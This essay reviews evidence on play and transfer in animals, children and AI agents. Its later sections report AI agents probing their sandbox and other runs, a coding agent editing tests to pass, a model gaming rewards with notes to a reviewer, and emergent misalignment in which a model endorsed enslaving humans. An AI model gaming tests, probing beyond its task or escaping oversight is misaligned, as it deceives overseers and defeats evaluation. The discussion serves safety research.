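A threshold would help explain why the meerkat and rat studies disagree. Even Sharpe's least playful pups played, and if all 45 had passed the threshold, differences in how much they played would predict nothing about them as adults. A pup that never played might still have turned out very differently. The same problem applies to Caro's cats, because a kitten without toys can still pounce on its siblings. Sharpe's data support the conclusion that playing more than other meerkats doesn't help, which is narrower than Sharpe's own conclusion that play is unlikely to improve fighting or social bonds in any mammal.

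The quality of play matters as well as the amount. Ham, Szabo and colleagues (2024), in *Quality not quantity*, took rats from a strain that plays little and raised them with partners from a more playful strain. These rats played less than those raised with their own strain, and their play was of lower quality. As adults they had poorer social skills and larger dendritic trees in the medial prefrontal cortex.

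Plenty of opportunity to play isn't always enough either. In a 2026 study, Ham and two colleagues raised 54 male rats in large groups, where they could play as much as they liked. As adults, 11 (20.4%) still turned playful encounters into aggression. These rats had played as often as the others, but their prefrontal neurons resembled those of rats deprived of play. In *Early-age social play influences rat cognition*, Ferreira (2026) takes the results to mean that the long-term benefits of play depend on how rats regulate and reciprocate it.

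Ham's 2025 thesis, *Going beyond the dyadic paradigm*, suggests that swapping roles during play fights likely helps rats become socially competent adults. In a good play fight, the rat on top often ends up underneath. Group-raised rats that swapped roles less often became less socially competent adults. The causation could run the other way, since a rat whose brain is already developing unusually might find it harder to take turns. Ham found some support for this, as rats that had spent time in isolation as newborns later played less and swapped roles less with unfamiliar partners.

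### Survival and breeding

If play is useful, playful animals should live longer or have more young. The best-known evidence is Robert and Johanna Fagen's 2004 report that brown bear cubs in Alaska were more likely to survive if they played more. Ryan and colleagues describe this as play reducing stress-related deaths. *Juvenile social play predicts adult reproductive success in male bottlenose dolphins* (Holmes, Krützen and colleagues, 2024) found a link between play and breeding in the wild.

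A correlation of this kind can't show that play was the cause. A well-fed cub has energy to play and is also more likely to live through the winter. A sick cub may stop playing some time before it dies. *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats* (Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues, 2002) found that wild meerkats played more when they got extra food. If well-fed meerkats also survive better, play and survival will be correlated even if play has no effect on survival.

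The Fagens accounted for the cubs' condition, the supply of salmon and differences between mothers, which makes the result more convincing. But observers can judge a wild cub's health only roughly, and whatever they miss can still affect both play and survival. Settling the matter would require changing how much some cubs play without changing anything else. Nobody has found a way to do that with bears, and even the squirrel experiment did not entirely achieve this.

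### Specific skills or general readiness

Play probably leaves general readiness more than specific skills. Better balance, more self-control with other animals and a different response to unfamiliar places would all be useful in many situations. The mating problems of male rats come closest to a missing specific skill, but those males might also have been worse at anything that requires close coordination with another animal.

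Much of this readiness consists of dispositions, such as how early a squirrel flees or whether a rat turns a game into a fight. Early play seems to affect these dispositions at least as much as it affects physical skills. An exploratory phase might therefore change a learner's general behavior even if it teaches no identifiable task.

There are two reasons not to apply these findings directly to training. First, most of the rat experiments show what goes wrong when an animal misses a normal part of its development, not what a learner gains from an extra phase. Second, play fighting gives a young rat constant feedback about how far it can go, because a rat that nips too hard may get bitten or lose its playmate. If rats learn self-control from that feedback, a training phase without consequences would leave out the part of play that matters most.

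## What children carry over from play

In rats and squirrels, play seems to affect general readiness more than specific skills. Children, by contrast, often learn something specific by playing, but there is little good evidence that play improves their general abilities. Different methods may explain some of this difference, because most of the rat experiments deprived the animals of play, while researchers usually give children extra play or compare those who play more with those who play less.

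A child playing with sticks and clamps may discover that a clamp can hold two sticks together. Near transfer is using that knowledge of the objects on a similar task, such as making a longer tool to reach a ball under a sofa. Far transfer would be an improvement in a general ability, such as solving unrelated puzzles or doing arithmetic at school.

### Rules learned from toys

In experiments published in 2017, Zi Sim and Fei Xu gave two- and three-year-olds machines that switched on when the right block touched them. In some cases the right block matched the machine's shape, and in others its colour. An experimenter showed some of the children how to work the machines, while others just played with them briefly. Across four experiments, the children who played learned the general rule about as well as the children who were taught. Learning the rule is more useful than remembering which block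 works on which machine, because the rule also applies to new machines.

These toys suit free play well. A child loses nothing by trying the wrong block, and each attempt gives a clear result immediately, so children are less likely than the beekeepers to get stuck with a false belief. Children also tend to look for useful evidence. Schulz describes a study in which 11-month-olds banged toys that had seemed to pass through a wall but dropped toys that had seemed to float in the air.

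Free play doesn't always work as well as teaching, though. Sim and Xu (2015), in *Toddlers Learn with Facilitated Play, Not Free Play*, found that 19-month-olds learned this kind of rule only when an experimenter or a parent helped their play along. *Chinese Children Learning Higher-Order Generalizations through Free Play* reports that children aged two and a half to four learned the rule through free play but did better when taught.

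### The stick problem

In 1976, Kathy Sylva, Jerome Bruner and Paul Genova published the best-known experiment on play and problem solving. Preschool children had to get a piece of chalk out of a transparent box by clamping two sticks together, dislodging the chalk and raking it towards themselves. *The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development* (Lillard, Lerner and colleagues, 2012) describes the procedure. All the children first watched a one-minute demonstration in which an adult put a clamp on a single stick. One group then played with ten sticks and seven clamps for nine minutes. A second group watched the adult join two sticks in another one-minute demonstration, and a third went straight to the problem. Children who weren't using the tools got up to five hints, ending with direct instructions.

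About 40% of both the players and the children who had watched the second demonstration got the chalk without a hint. Both groups did better than the third. *A Pilot Study on Object Play and Tool Use* repeats the original work's further claim that the players were more systematic and made better use of hints and failures. But Lillard and colleagues checked the figures in Sylva's thesis and found that the players had needed 74 hints in total, the watchers 77 and the third group 120. So nine minutes of play helped about as much as one more minute of watching. The players did have to find out for themselves that a clamp could join two sticks, so they had learned something they could use.

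Smith and Dutton repeated the experiment in 1979 with a demonstration that lasted as long as the play, and added a harder problem that needed three sticks. Children who had played and children who had watched did equally well on the original problem, but those who had played solved the harder one faster. This looked like evidence that play prepares children for new problems.

However, Smith and his colleagues worried that the experimenters might have influenced the results. An experimenter who expects the players to do well might give them a hint a little sooner without noticing. In 1983, Simon and Smith repeated the study with an experimenter who didn't know which children had played, and the players' advantage disappeared. A 1985 experiment that matched how the children received hints supported the same explanation.

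Studies of creativity had a similar problem. In 1973, Dansky and Silverman found that children who had played with some everyday objects thought of more uses for them than other children did. Two years later they found the same effect with objects the children had not played with, which would be a form of transfer. But the experimenter in this test keeps asking for more uses until the child seems to have run out, and may keep asking for longer if they expect more answers from that child. In 1987, Smith and Whitney tried to replicate the 1973 result with testers who didn't know what each child had done. They found no significant differences, and the control group had the highest average score.

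The benefits of extra adult attention can also be mistaken for benefits of play. In many training studies, an adult spends hours encouraging children to act out stories, while the comparison group gets less attention. When researchers gave both groups similar attention, the play group's advantage in creativity disappeared. In a 2008 study by Moore and Russ, children who did puzzles with an adult even improved more at thinking of uses for objects than children an adult had trained in pretend play.

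### Three ways pretend play could matter

Lillard and colleagues' review covers more than 150 studies, according to the University of Virginia, where they worked. It focuses mainly on pretend play, in which a child knowingly treats one thing as another, such as a banana as a telephone. It compares three ways pretending could be related to a child's development.

- Pretending could be essential, as the psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought. Children who pretend more should then consistently do better, and nothing else should work as well.
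- It could be one of several routes to the same ability. Extra pretending would then help, but so would other activities, such as talking with an adult.
- It could be a by-product of something else that does the work. For example, some adults talk a lot with children about thoughts and feelings and also encourage them to pretend. If only the talking helps, children who pretend more will still do better on average, but getting other children to pretend won't help them.

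The table shows what Lillard and colleagues concluded for each ability.

| Ability | Essential | One of several routes | By-product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creativity | No | No | Best supported |
| Intelligence | No | No | Best supported |
| Conservation (knowing that water poured into a taller glass is still the same amount) | No | No | Best supported |
| Theory of mind (understanding what others think and believe) | No | Possible | Best supported |
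| Problem solving | No | No | No |
| Reasoning from false premises | No | Yes | Possible |
| Social skills | No | Possible | Possible |
| Language | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Storytelling and memory for stories | Possible | Possible | Less likely |
| Executive function (self-control, working memory and attention) | Unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Emotion regulation | Possible | Unclear | Too few studies |

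The row for problem solving has no positive entry because performance on the stick problem correlated with building things, such as block towers, but not with pretend play.

The only "yes" in the table comes from puzzles such as "Dogs live in trees. Rex is a dog. Does Rex live in a tree?" Young children answer these better when an adult presents them as make-believe. But other ways of getting children to accept the premises also work, so pretending may help only because it draws attention to the premises.

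The evidence for a real benefit is strongest for storytelling. In a 1980 study, Dansky had 12 preschoolers from low-income families act out everyday scenes in nine half-hour sessions over three weeks. These children did better than the other children on nine of ten measures of remembering and telling stories, as assessed by testers who didn't know which group each child was in. Acting out scenes is close to telling a story, so this is probably near transfer. The group was also very small, and Lillard and colleagues call for a larger replication.

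### Replies and later trials

"Possible" in the table often means only that nobody had done a good enough study. Lillard and colleagues say the studies' methods are too weak to choose firmly between the three accounts. The review is therefore stronger evidence against confident claims about pretend play's benefits than for the claim that it has no effect.

Some of the replies argue that the review is still too negative. Nicolopoulou and Ilgaz object in *What do we know about pretend play and narrative development?* that the review dismisses too much of the research on storytelling, most of which dates from the 1970s and 1980s. *The Role of Make-Believe* agrees that executive function has been studied too little, but disputes the review's conclusion that pretending probably doesn't improve it.

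Harris and Jalloul make a more basic objection in *Running on Empty*. They suggest that studies of how often children pretend may be unable to show whether pretending is crucial, because nearly all the children, like the meerkats, may already play enough to get the benefit. This could well be right, but if so, extra play would be less useful for a child who already plays.

At least two later randomised trials were more favourable. Rachel Thibodeau and colleagues reported in 2016 that pretend play with fantastical themes improved executive function, and Thalia Goldstein and Matthew Lerner reported in 2018 that dramatic pretend games improved emotional control. Both trials were fairly small, and each tested one kind of adult-led play. Lillard later told Knowable Magazine that the studies since the review had not made the evidence clearer.

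### Mathematics games in Delhi

Most studies of children's play are small and end within weeks. *Cognitive science in the field* (Dillon, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger experiment, with 1,540 children, aged about five on average, in 214 preschools in poor areas of Delhi. The researchers randomly assigned each preschool to mathematics games, social games or its usual programme. The games replaced part of the usual programme for three hours a week over four months.

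In the mathematics games, children compared and added groups of dots without counting them, picked out the odd shape in a set, found places on simple maps and moved along a board. The social games had the same rules but used faces, so children sorted pictures by how happy the person looked or followed somebody's gaze. This let the researchers separate the effect of the mathematics from that of playing games with an adult.

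In the tests of intuitive mathematics, children compared groups of dots and picked the odd shape out. The tests of symbolic mathematics covered topics such as number words, numerals and the names of shapes, and the later ones concentrated on what primary schools teach. The table shows how far each group was ahead of children in the usual programme, in standard deviations.

| Time since the games ended | Mathematics games, intuitive tests | Mathematics games, symbolic tests | Social games, intuitive tests | Social games, symbolic tests |
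| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 months | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 6 to 9 months | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 12 to 15 months | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The gain in intuitive mathematics lasted at least a year after the games ended, although the children had nothing similar to practise with at home or at school. Most of the gain seems to have been with shapes. At the last test, children who had played the mathematics games found the odd shape 49% of the time, compared with 41% for children in the usual programme. At comparing dots, the two groups scored 71% and 68%. This is near transfer, since the games had included both tasks, but it is still impressive because the children had learned in a friendly group and took the tests alone on a laptop, under time pressure and without being told whether they were right.

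The gain in symbolic mathematics had disappeared by the middle of the first school year. By then, children who had played the mathematical games did about as well on the symbolic tests as children who had played the social games. Both kinds of game took the same amount of time, so any loss of ordinary lessons, which included numbers, is unlikely to explain why the mathematical group had no advantage. The mathematical content of the games had therefore made no detectable difference to how well children learned mathematics at school.

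The games did not hold the children back either. Esther Duflo, one of the researchers, told MIT News that all the children had learned the school material equally well. School probably erased the early lead by teaching symbols to everyone, but it did not teach children to compare groups of dots. Reward training probably erased most of the early lead of Xiong and colleagues' language models in the same way. A further analysis by Dillon and colleagues fits this explanation, since the benefits lasted better in children who returned to preschool than in those who started primary school.

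The experiment also shows that correlations can be a misleading guide to what training will improve. Among children in the usual programme, those with better intuitive mathematics also tended to be better at symbolic mathematics, but the games produced a lasting improvement only in intuitive mathematics.

### Why a little guidance may help

Dillon and colleagues suggest connecting the games directly to number words and written symbols, or having children play them while they learn those symbols at school. An adult would then help the children make the connection they apparently didn't make on their own.

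This is close to guided play, in which an adult with a learning goal gives hints or asks questions but leaves the child some choice about what to do. Skene, O'Farrelly and colleagues (2022) reviewed 39 studies of guided play in *Can guidance during play enhance children's learning and development in educational contexts?* and combined results from 17. They express differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages. The University of Cambridge's *Learning through 'guided' play can be as effective as direct instruction* gives 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as a medium one and 0.8 as a large one.

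Skene and colleagues found that guided play led to better early mathematics (effect size 0.24), knowledge of shapes (0.63) and switching between tasks (0.40) than direct instruction did. They found no clear difference between the two in literacy, social skills or other kinds of self-control. Guided play was much better than free play for learning words about space (0.93). When they combined one main result from each study, whatever it measured, guided play was ahead of free play by 0.68 but ahead of direct instruction by only 0.13, which could easily be due to chance.

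These figures probably overstate the benefits. Studies with fewer than 50 children found an average advantage of 0.41, while larger ones found 0.08. Skene and colleagues also found signs that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published, and they rated 38 of the 39 studies as having a high risk of bias. Some of the advantage over free play may again come from extra adult attention. The result for early mathematics comes from only two studies, and most of the children were probably in a single Danish trial.

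Even so, there are good reasons to expect light guidance to help with transfer. A child playing with cardboard triangles may learn only what those triangles look like. If an adult asks what they all have in common, the child is more likely to notice the three corners and then recognise a long, thin triangle as well. Guidance can also lead a child to try the cases that reveal a rule, and it gives the child less to keep in mind at once. A question or hint is also less likely to discourage exploring than a full demonstration, which did discourage it in Bonawitz and colleagues' experiment.

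Nobody has shown that guided play produces longer-lasting or broader learning than free play. Skene and colleagues used only results from the end of each programme, and few of the studies they reviewed had tested children again later. The best evidence for lasting effects comes from the Delhi experiment, but it compared adult-led games with a preschool programme and did not include free play.

### Skills, attitudes and penalties

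Children who explore with little at stake fairly reliably learn how the things they explore work, if they get clear feedback. With months of practice, they can also be better at similar tasks a year later. Researchers have not shown that such exploration reliably makes children more intelligent, more creative or better at school. If training works similarly, an exploratory phase will help most when its environment closely resembles the later work, and varied play won't necessarily produce general ability.

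There is much less evidence about dispositions. Play might make children more curious or more willing to keep trying, but Skene and colleagues note that studies of guided play rarely measured motivation, persistence or enjoyment. Dillon and colleagues tried to measure motivation for school learning, but the children's answers were too inconsistent to show whether the games had changed it. These studies could therefore have missed a lasting change in children's attitudes.

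These studies also don't isolate the effect of removing penalties, because the children who watched a demonstration or did puzzles generally faced no penalties either. The groups differed in how much the children chose for themselves and how much an adult helped. The results therefore show what self-directed exploration can teach, but not what children would have learned if their mistakes had been penalized.

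## Which skills carry over from open-ended training in AI agents

AI agents allow a cleaner comparison than children do. Researchers can start with two identical agents, give only one a period of open-ended training, and then set both the same task. In open-ended training, new tasks or goals keep arising and there is no fixed final objective. Agents in the older experiments stored what they learned in their weights, while those in the most detailed recent experiment kept everything in text files and their weights never changed.

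### Transfer tests from 2019 to 2023

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. Hiders gained a point while no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, and seekers scored the opposite. The agents got no reward for touching objects, but after about 25 million games the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and the hiders soon learned to lock the ramps away. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far from the play area, so this open-ended training clearly included penalties.

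The researchers then gave the hide-and-seek agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had explored for a novelty reward. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks, including locking a box and finding the way back. They did slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved behind a wall. Most surprisingly, they learned to build a shelter around a post a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though hiders had practised building shelters over hundreds of millions of games.

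Baker and colleagues think the skills in the network were entangled and hard to adapt, so the agents mainly reused what they had learned about perceiving and remembering their surroundings. The test may also have contributed, because before each task the researchers replaced the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into actions, with an untrained one. This would have erased part of any building routine.

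DeepMind used much more varied training for the agents in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Its simulated world, XLand, combined different landscapes, goals and opponents, and the training system kept changing the mix of tasks as the agents improved. The final agent scored at least some points in every test game where scoring was possible. The researchers also tested agents on hand-written tasks kept out of XLand training. An agent trained from scratch on these tasks for 30 minutes reached about 9% of an upper limit on the score. The XLand agent started well ahead, reaching 39% with no further training and 77% after 30 minutes of it. These percentages are somewhat too low because the limit is higher than any agent could score.

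One skill that carried over was using trial and error in unfamiliar situations. When the agent didn't know how to reach a goal, it moved objects around until something worked. In one task, it had to get to an upper floor without a ramp, which it had never had to do in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge, then fixed the slab in place and walked up.

The agents may also have carried over a bad assumption. No training world contained a place agents couldn't get out of. When a test included a chasm, the agents fell in and stayed there, and the researchers suggest that they assumed they could not get trapped. An exploratory phase in which every mistake is reversible could similarly produce an agent that explores well but has no caution, and nobody would notice until it made a mistake it couldn't undo.

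Training also changed the agents' dispositions. In one test game, an agent could use either of two equally distant balls, and another player wanted one of them. Agents that had trained longer were more likely to take the ball the other player didn't want, although this didn't necessarily raise their average score in that game.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind trained an agent called AdA on tasks with hidden rules. For instance, two objects might vanish when they touched and leave a third in their place. AdA had several tries at each task and remembered them only until the next task began. With its weights fixed, it could work out new tasks within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players. So AdA's weights kept a way of experimenting but not the particular rules it discovered.

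### When longer exploration did not help

All of these agents had a task reward during training. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) removed that reward during exploration, making it the closest of the older experiments to an unpenalized phase. Simulated robots explored for up to 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward, such as one for surprising results. They then had 100,000 steps to learn a task, such as running or reaching for a target. *URLB* tested eight kinds of intrinsic reward on 12 tasks.

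The best methods reached 40% to 70% of the score of an agent trained on the task itself for 2 million steps. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer exploration either didn't improve later learning or made it worse. When the robots received exact measurements of their own positions, an agent that had never explored did about as well as most that had. Exploration was more useful when the robots had to learn from images. As in hide-and-seek, learning to perceive the world seems to have carried over better than learning to act in it.

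One reason may be that a novelty reward, as *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) points out, keeps changing during the exploratory phase. A robot that has run out of ordinary movements to discover has to try stranger ones, and these may be a poor starting point for learning to walk. If so, a developer would do better to save copies of the agent throughout the phase and test each one than to assume the last is the best.

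### Thirteen agents on an island

Agents built on language models start with a lot of general knowledge and need much less experience. *AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek with agents that see only first-person images and keep written playbooks of what they learn. These agents quickly arrived at strategies much like those from 2019. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model's internet training text may have included descriptions of the earlier strategies.

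Cloos and colleagues at MIT placed 13 agents, each alone, on copies of a simulated island for 30 hours and gave them no game to play. Each agent was Claude Code, a coding assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.7. It could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things by typing commands. The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the researchers reset the island and cleared the agent's conversation, but the agent kept its own files, including one for events and one for knowledge and techniques. If it stopped, an automatic message told it to carry on doing whatever it wanted.

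The agents built towers, climbed the platforms, tested how far things flew, and used the ring as a basketball hoop. One used the cubes to draw a new figure, such as an anchor or a butterfly, every hour for 25 hours. Some occasionally did nothing except answer the automatic messages with a single full stop.

The researchers then gave each agent four goals, with an hour on a fresh copy of the island for each. They compared the 13 agents with 13 newcomers, which were identical except that their memory files contained only the initial instructions. The Spire in the table is the island's highest point.

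| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
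| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, and every agent built higher than 4 blocks |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to discover that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes. The researchers had hidden this feature in the island for agents to find, and nearly all of the 13 agents found it during their 30 hours.

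Six agents also discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump keeps the speed of the jump and flies much higher. Cloos and colleagues didn't know about this feature, which an AI coding assistant had added without being asked while writing the code for the island.

These are good results for agents that had no task to prepare for, but they show near transfer, because the agents were tested on the island they had explored. An agent's notes on how to climb the Spire, with coordinates, would be useless on another island. No group spent 30 hours practising the four goals, so we can't tell from the experiment whether free exploration works better than practice. Part of the explorers' advantage was that they had more time. One newcomer built two towers, recorded the goal as met, and then tried other things. It threw the rock, noticed the new cubes, and had five towers standing before its hour was over.

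### How free the agents were

The agents had no assigned task, but the main prompt described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning. To see how much this mattered, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents with a much shorter prompt that left out the description. These agents took up about the same range of activities, but the researchers don't report how they did on the four goals, so the transfer result applies to agents with the curiosity prompt.

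Even the shorter set-up kept the templates for the memory files. The knowledge template included instructions to write notes that would guide the agent's future behaviour, mark what it had verified and correct what turned out to be wrong. These are good instructions for learning, and without them a model might have explored just as much but kept less of what it found.

The model's earlier training probably mattered more than the description. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had the full curiosity prompt but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. An exploratory phase of this kind therefore depends on the model already tending to explore.

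### Deleting a skill from the notes

Because both groups had the same weights, the difference between them had to come from the notes. Cloos and colleagues tested this on three agents they had selected. They deleted every mention of one technique or belief from each agent's notes, then ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each goal.

One agent lost its notes on making cubes with the rock. It went from building six towers to two, the number the original cubes allow, and its scores on the other three goals stayed about the same. Another agent lost its notes on throwing in mid-jump. It then took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a block onto the Spire, but it put more objects there than before. It probably went back to carrying them up, which is slower for a single block but more reliable.

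The third agent had written, falsely, that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. Its experience had made it worse at something a newcomer could do. After the researchers deleted those few lines, the agent built significantly taller towers.

A similar error kept another agent on the ground for 30 hours. It had recorded as verified that jumping barely lifts the body, and added the advice "Climbing is a dead end". It never got onto a platform, either during the 30 hours or in the tests, although other agents jumped onto platforms all the time. This is the same learning trap the beekeepers fell into, but without any penalty, and the note reinforced the mistake every hour. A different agent had recorded that the rock couldn't be placed, but it tried again from a greater height and used the rock to reach the Spire. Telling agents to retest old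 conclusions from time to time may therefore help in an exploratory phase.

The edits give strong evidence about these three agents. But the repeated runs all started from the same three sets of notes, so they don't show how often an agent's skills can be separated this neatly.

### Safe playgrounds

Cloos and colleagues warn that an agent that chooses its own activities may become worse at following instructions and harder to oversee. They say that, like a child, it should be able to play when the setting is right and do as asked when it isn't. For example, it should not improvise when controlling a car on the road or a robot in a factory. They recommend developing play alongside existing safety methods, in closed worlds that record everything.

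The early runs, which had no sandbox, show why the world has to be closed. Some agents read the island's source code, and some found other runs and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the names and arrangement of the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment, and wrote notes about what it might be testing. Nobody had asked them to do any of this, but one would expect it from agents that look into everything within reach. The same kind of curiosity led to the discovery of the mid-jump throw. That discovery was harmless on the island, but in a coding sandbox the equivalent could be finding a flaw in the scoring script.

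Laskin and colleagues raise the related concern that robots exploring without a task reward could damage themselves or their surroundings. They suggest research on exploring within limits that people set. Such limits can be physical, like the sandbox, so a training phase can restrict an agent without penalizing it.

### Weights compared with notes

An agent's notes are useful because anyone can read them, but they may be wrong. One island agent recorded that it had juggled two blocks for ten rounds without a miss. When it later tried 50 rounds, the program reported success after 2.4 seconds, although a single real throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The agent realised that it had mostly been re-grabbing the blocks just after letting go, and it cancelled the record. Someone who read only the original note would have believed it. Notes also leave out whatever the model already knew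 or tended to do before the exploratory phase.

The XLand researchers recorded the network's internal activity over 30,000 episodes and checked whether they could read particular facts from it. They could tell with at least 80% accuracy whether the agent was holding an object and whether it was in a state that earned reward. They had to decide in advance which facts to look for, so this method can confirm a suspicion about what a training phase left behind but can't produce a full list.

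A single skill may also be easier to remove from notes than from weights. Deleting a technique from the notes removed one skill, though in one of the three cases it also affected another goal. None of the experiments on weights tried to remove a single skill, which would be difficult if skills are as entangled as Baker and colleagues think. Adding a skill to the weights is easier. The XLand agent couldn't lead another player to a chosen spot at first, but learned to after 30 minutes of training.

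A developer can remove everything the phase left in an agent's notes by deleting them, and the agent then starts over. The equivalent for weights is to restore a copy saved before the phase, but this also discards all later training. A less drastic option is to train a new network to imitate an earlier agent, as DeepMind did for the first four billion steps of AdA's training. The researchers say this helped AdA overcome harmful representations from early training. However, imitation can also pass on habits the developer wants to remove.

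If a developer later trains the model on records of an agent that used its notes, the knowledge in the notes can move into the weights. Suppose the coding agent has written down that the scoring script doesn't check for altered tests. The developer can easily delete that line at first, but deleting it may not help after the model has been trained on a thousand transcripts in which the agent acted on it. Developers who want an exploratory phase to stay reversible should keep such transcripts out of later training, or at least check them first.

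### New abilities or more reliable ones

A skill that ends up in the weights may not be new. In 2025, Yue and colleagues concluded that in mathematics, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, rather than teaching it to do something new. The trained model does better on the first attempt, but the original model catches up if both get enough attempts.

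Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, repeated the comparison with agents that can search for information. Their measure, pass@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of searching. If a model has made n attempts and c of them were correct, the estimate is

pass@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

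where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For example, a model that succeeds in 2 of 64 attempts scores 3% for k = 1, 75% for k = 32 and 100% for k = 64. A small k measures reliability, and a large k comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve the problem at all.

The researchers started from a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy to imitate expert searches on 200 questions and another by reinforcement learning on the same questions, rewarding only correct answers. For each kind of question, the table shows how many of 100 test questions each model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

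| Kind of question | Original model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, without searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

A question of the last kind might ask for the nationality of a film's director, so the agent must first find out who the director is. After reinforcement learning, the agent could answer five of these questions that the original could not, and could no longer answer one that the original could. On a single attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse than the original, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%. This is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do.

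The evidence for that conclusion is thin. If training made no difference and six questions switched between solved and unsolved by luck, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. In mathematics, where the training had no overall effect, three questions switched in each direction. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't answer a question, because a model with a 1% chance on each attempt would fail all 64 about half the time. The difference between the two kinds of training is more convincing. On questions with dependent searches, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the imitating agent never solved, while the imitating agent solved only one that the other never did.

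Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting, in which training makes some of the model's existing strategies more common. That explanation also makes the gain look less like a new ability. In all five newly solved questions, the original model had found the right information with its first search but failed to use it properly in the second. The trained agent made similar searches and handled the results better. Imitation training, by contrast, cut the average number of different search sequences per question from about 40 to 15, which may be why the model could no longer solve some questions that the original could.

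Whether reweighting adds a capability depends partly on how "capability" is defined. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds when it tries. By that definition, reweighting that turns a one-in-a-thousand success into a reliable one adds a capability.

Reinforcement learning can give more weight to a useful strategy only if the model sometimes tries it, so an exploratory phase could help later training by getting the model to try more strategies. Zhai and colleagues gave an agent a small bonus for finding combinations of pages that no other attempt in the batch had found. On questions with dependent searches, the agent gained four correct answers and lost three, but the comparison isn't fair because a technical problem stopped its training after 700 of the planned 1,000 steps. The original model was already trying many different searches, which left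 little for a bonus to add.

Neither reweighting nor Xiong and colleagues' unrewarded phase can supply a new fact. The island agents already knew how to throw a rock, but they could learn only on the island that throwing it hard produces more cubes. An exploratory phase is therefore most likely to add something new when the environment contains information the model lacks and the agent can retain it.

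## How exploitable, unwatched environments form habits

An agent that finds a flaw in its scoring script has learned a fact about its sandbox, much as the island agents learned how to make extra cubes. If using the flaw earns reward, training will also make the agent more inclined to use it.

### From a lucky shortcut to a habit

Suppose the coding agent fails to repair a program and, more or less by chance, edits the tests instead. The tests pass, so the attempt scores 1, and the script subtracts nothing for the edit. The update makes the agent more likely to edit tests again, and each success reinforces the behavior. Eventually, editing the tests becomes its usual response to a hard bug. It may then do similar things elsewhere, such as altering the checking formula in a customer's spreadsheet.

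A missing penalty matters when the script scores the attempt, because a large enough penalty would stop the habit there. Even without a penalty, the habit grows only if the edit scores higher than a repair.

A monitor affects the model's weights only if people act on what they see. They can add a penalty, close the loophole or go back to an earlier copy of the model. Without a monitor, a habit that the scoring script can't detect grows for longer, and nobody may notice it until it appears somewhere else.

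Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a habit that the company caught early. In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model had begun writing these notes on tasks that didn't. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned this behaviour.

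Finding an exploit by chance may be the hardest step in forming a habit of using it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments in which Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit flawed coding tasks very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. If a model uses a shortcut once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 1,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of including it. An exploratory phase that makes unusual behaviour more common could therefore start a habit that ordinary training would not have started.

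### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can lead to broad harmful behaviour, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The trained model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selection of unrelated questions. In some of them it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave malicious advice.

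Code with hidden flaws can hurt the person who uses it, so the model may have learned to be harmful in general. Later that year, Mia Taylor and colleagues built over a thousand examples for *School of Reward Hacks* in which an assistant exploits the way its work is scored on small tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The exploits themselves were harmless, such as repeating keywords when the score depended on how many a text contained.

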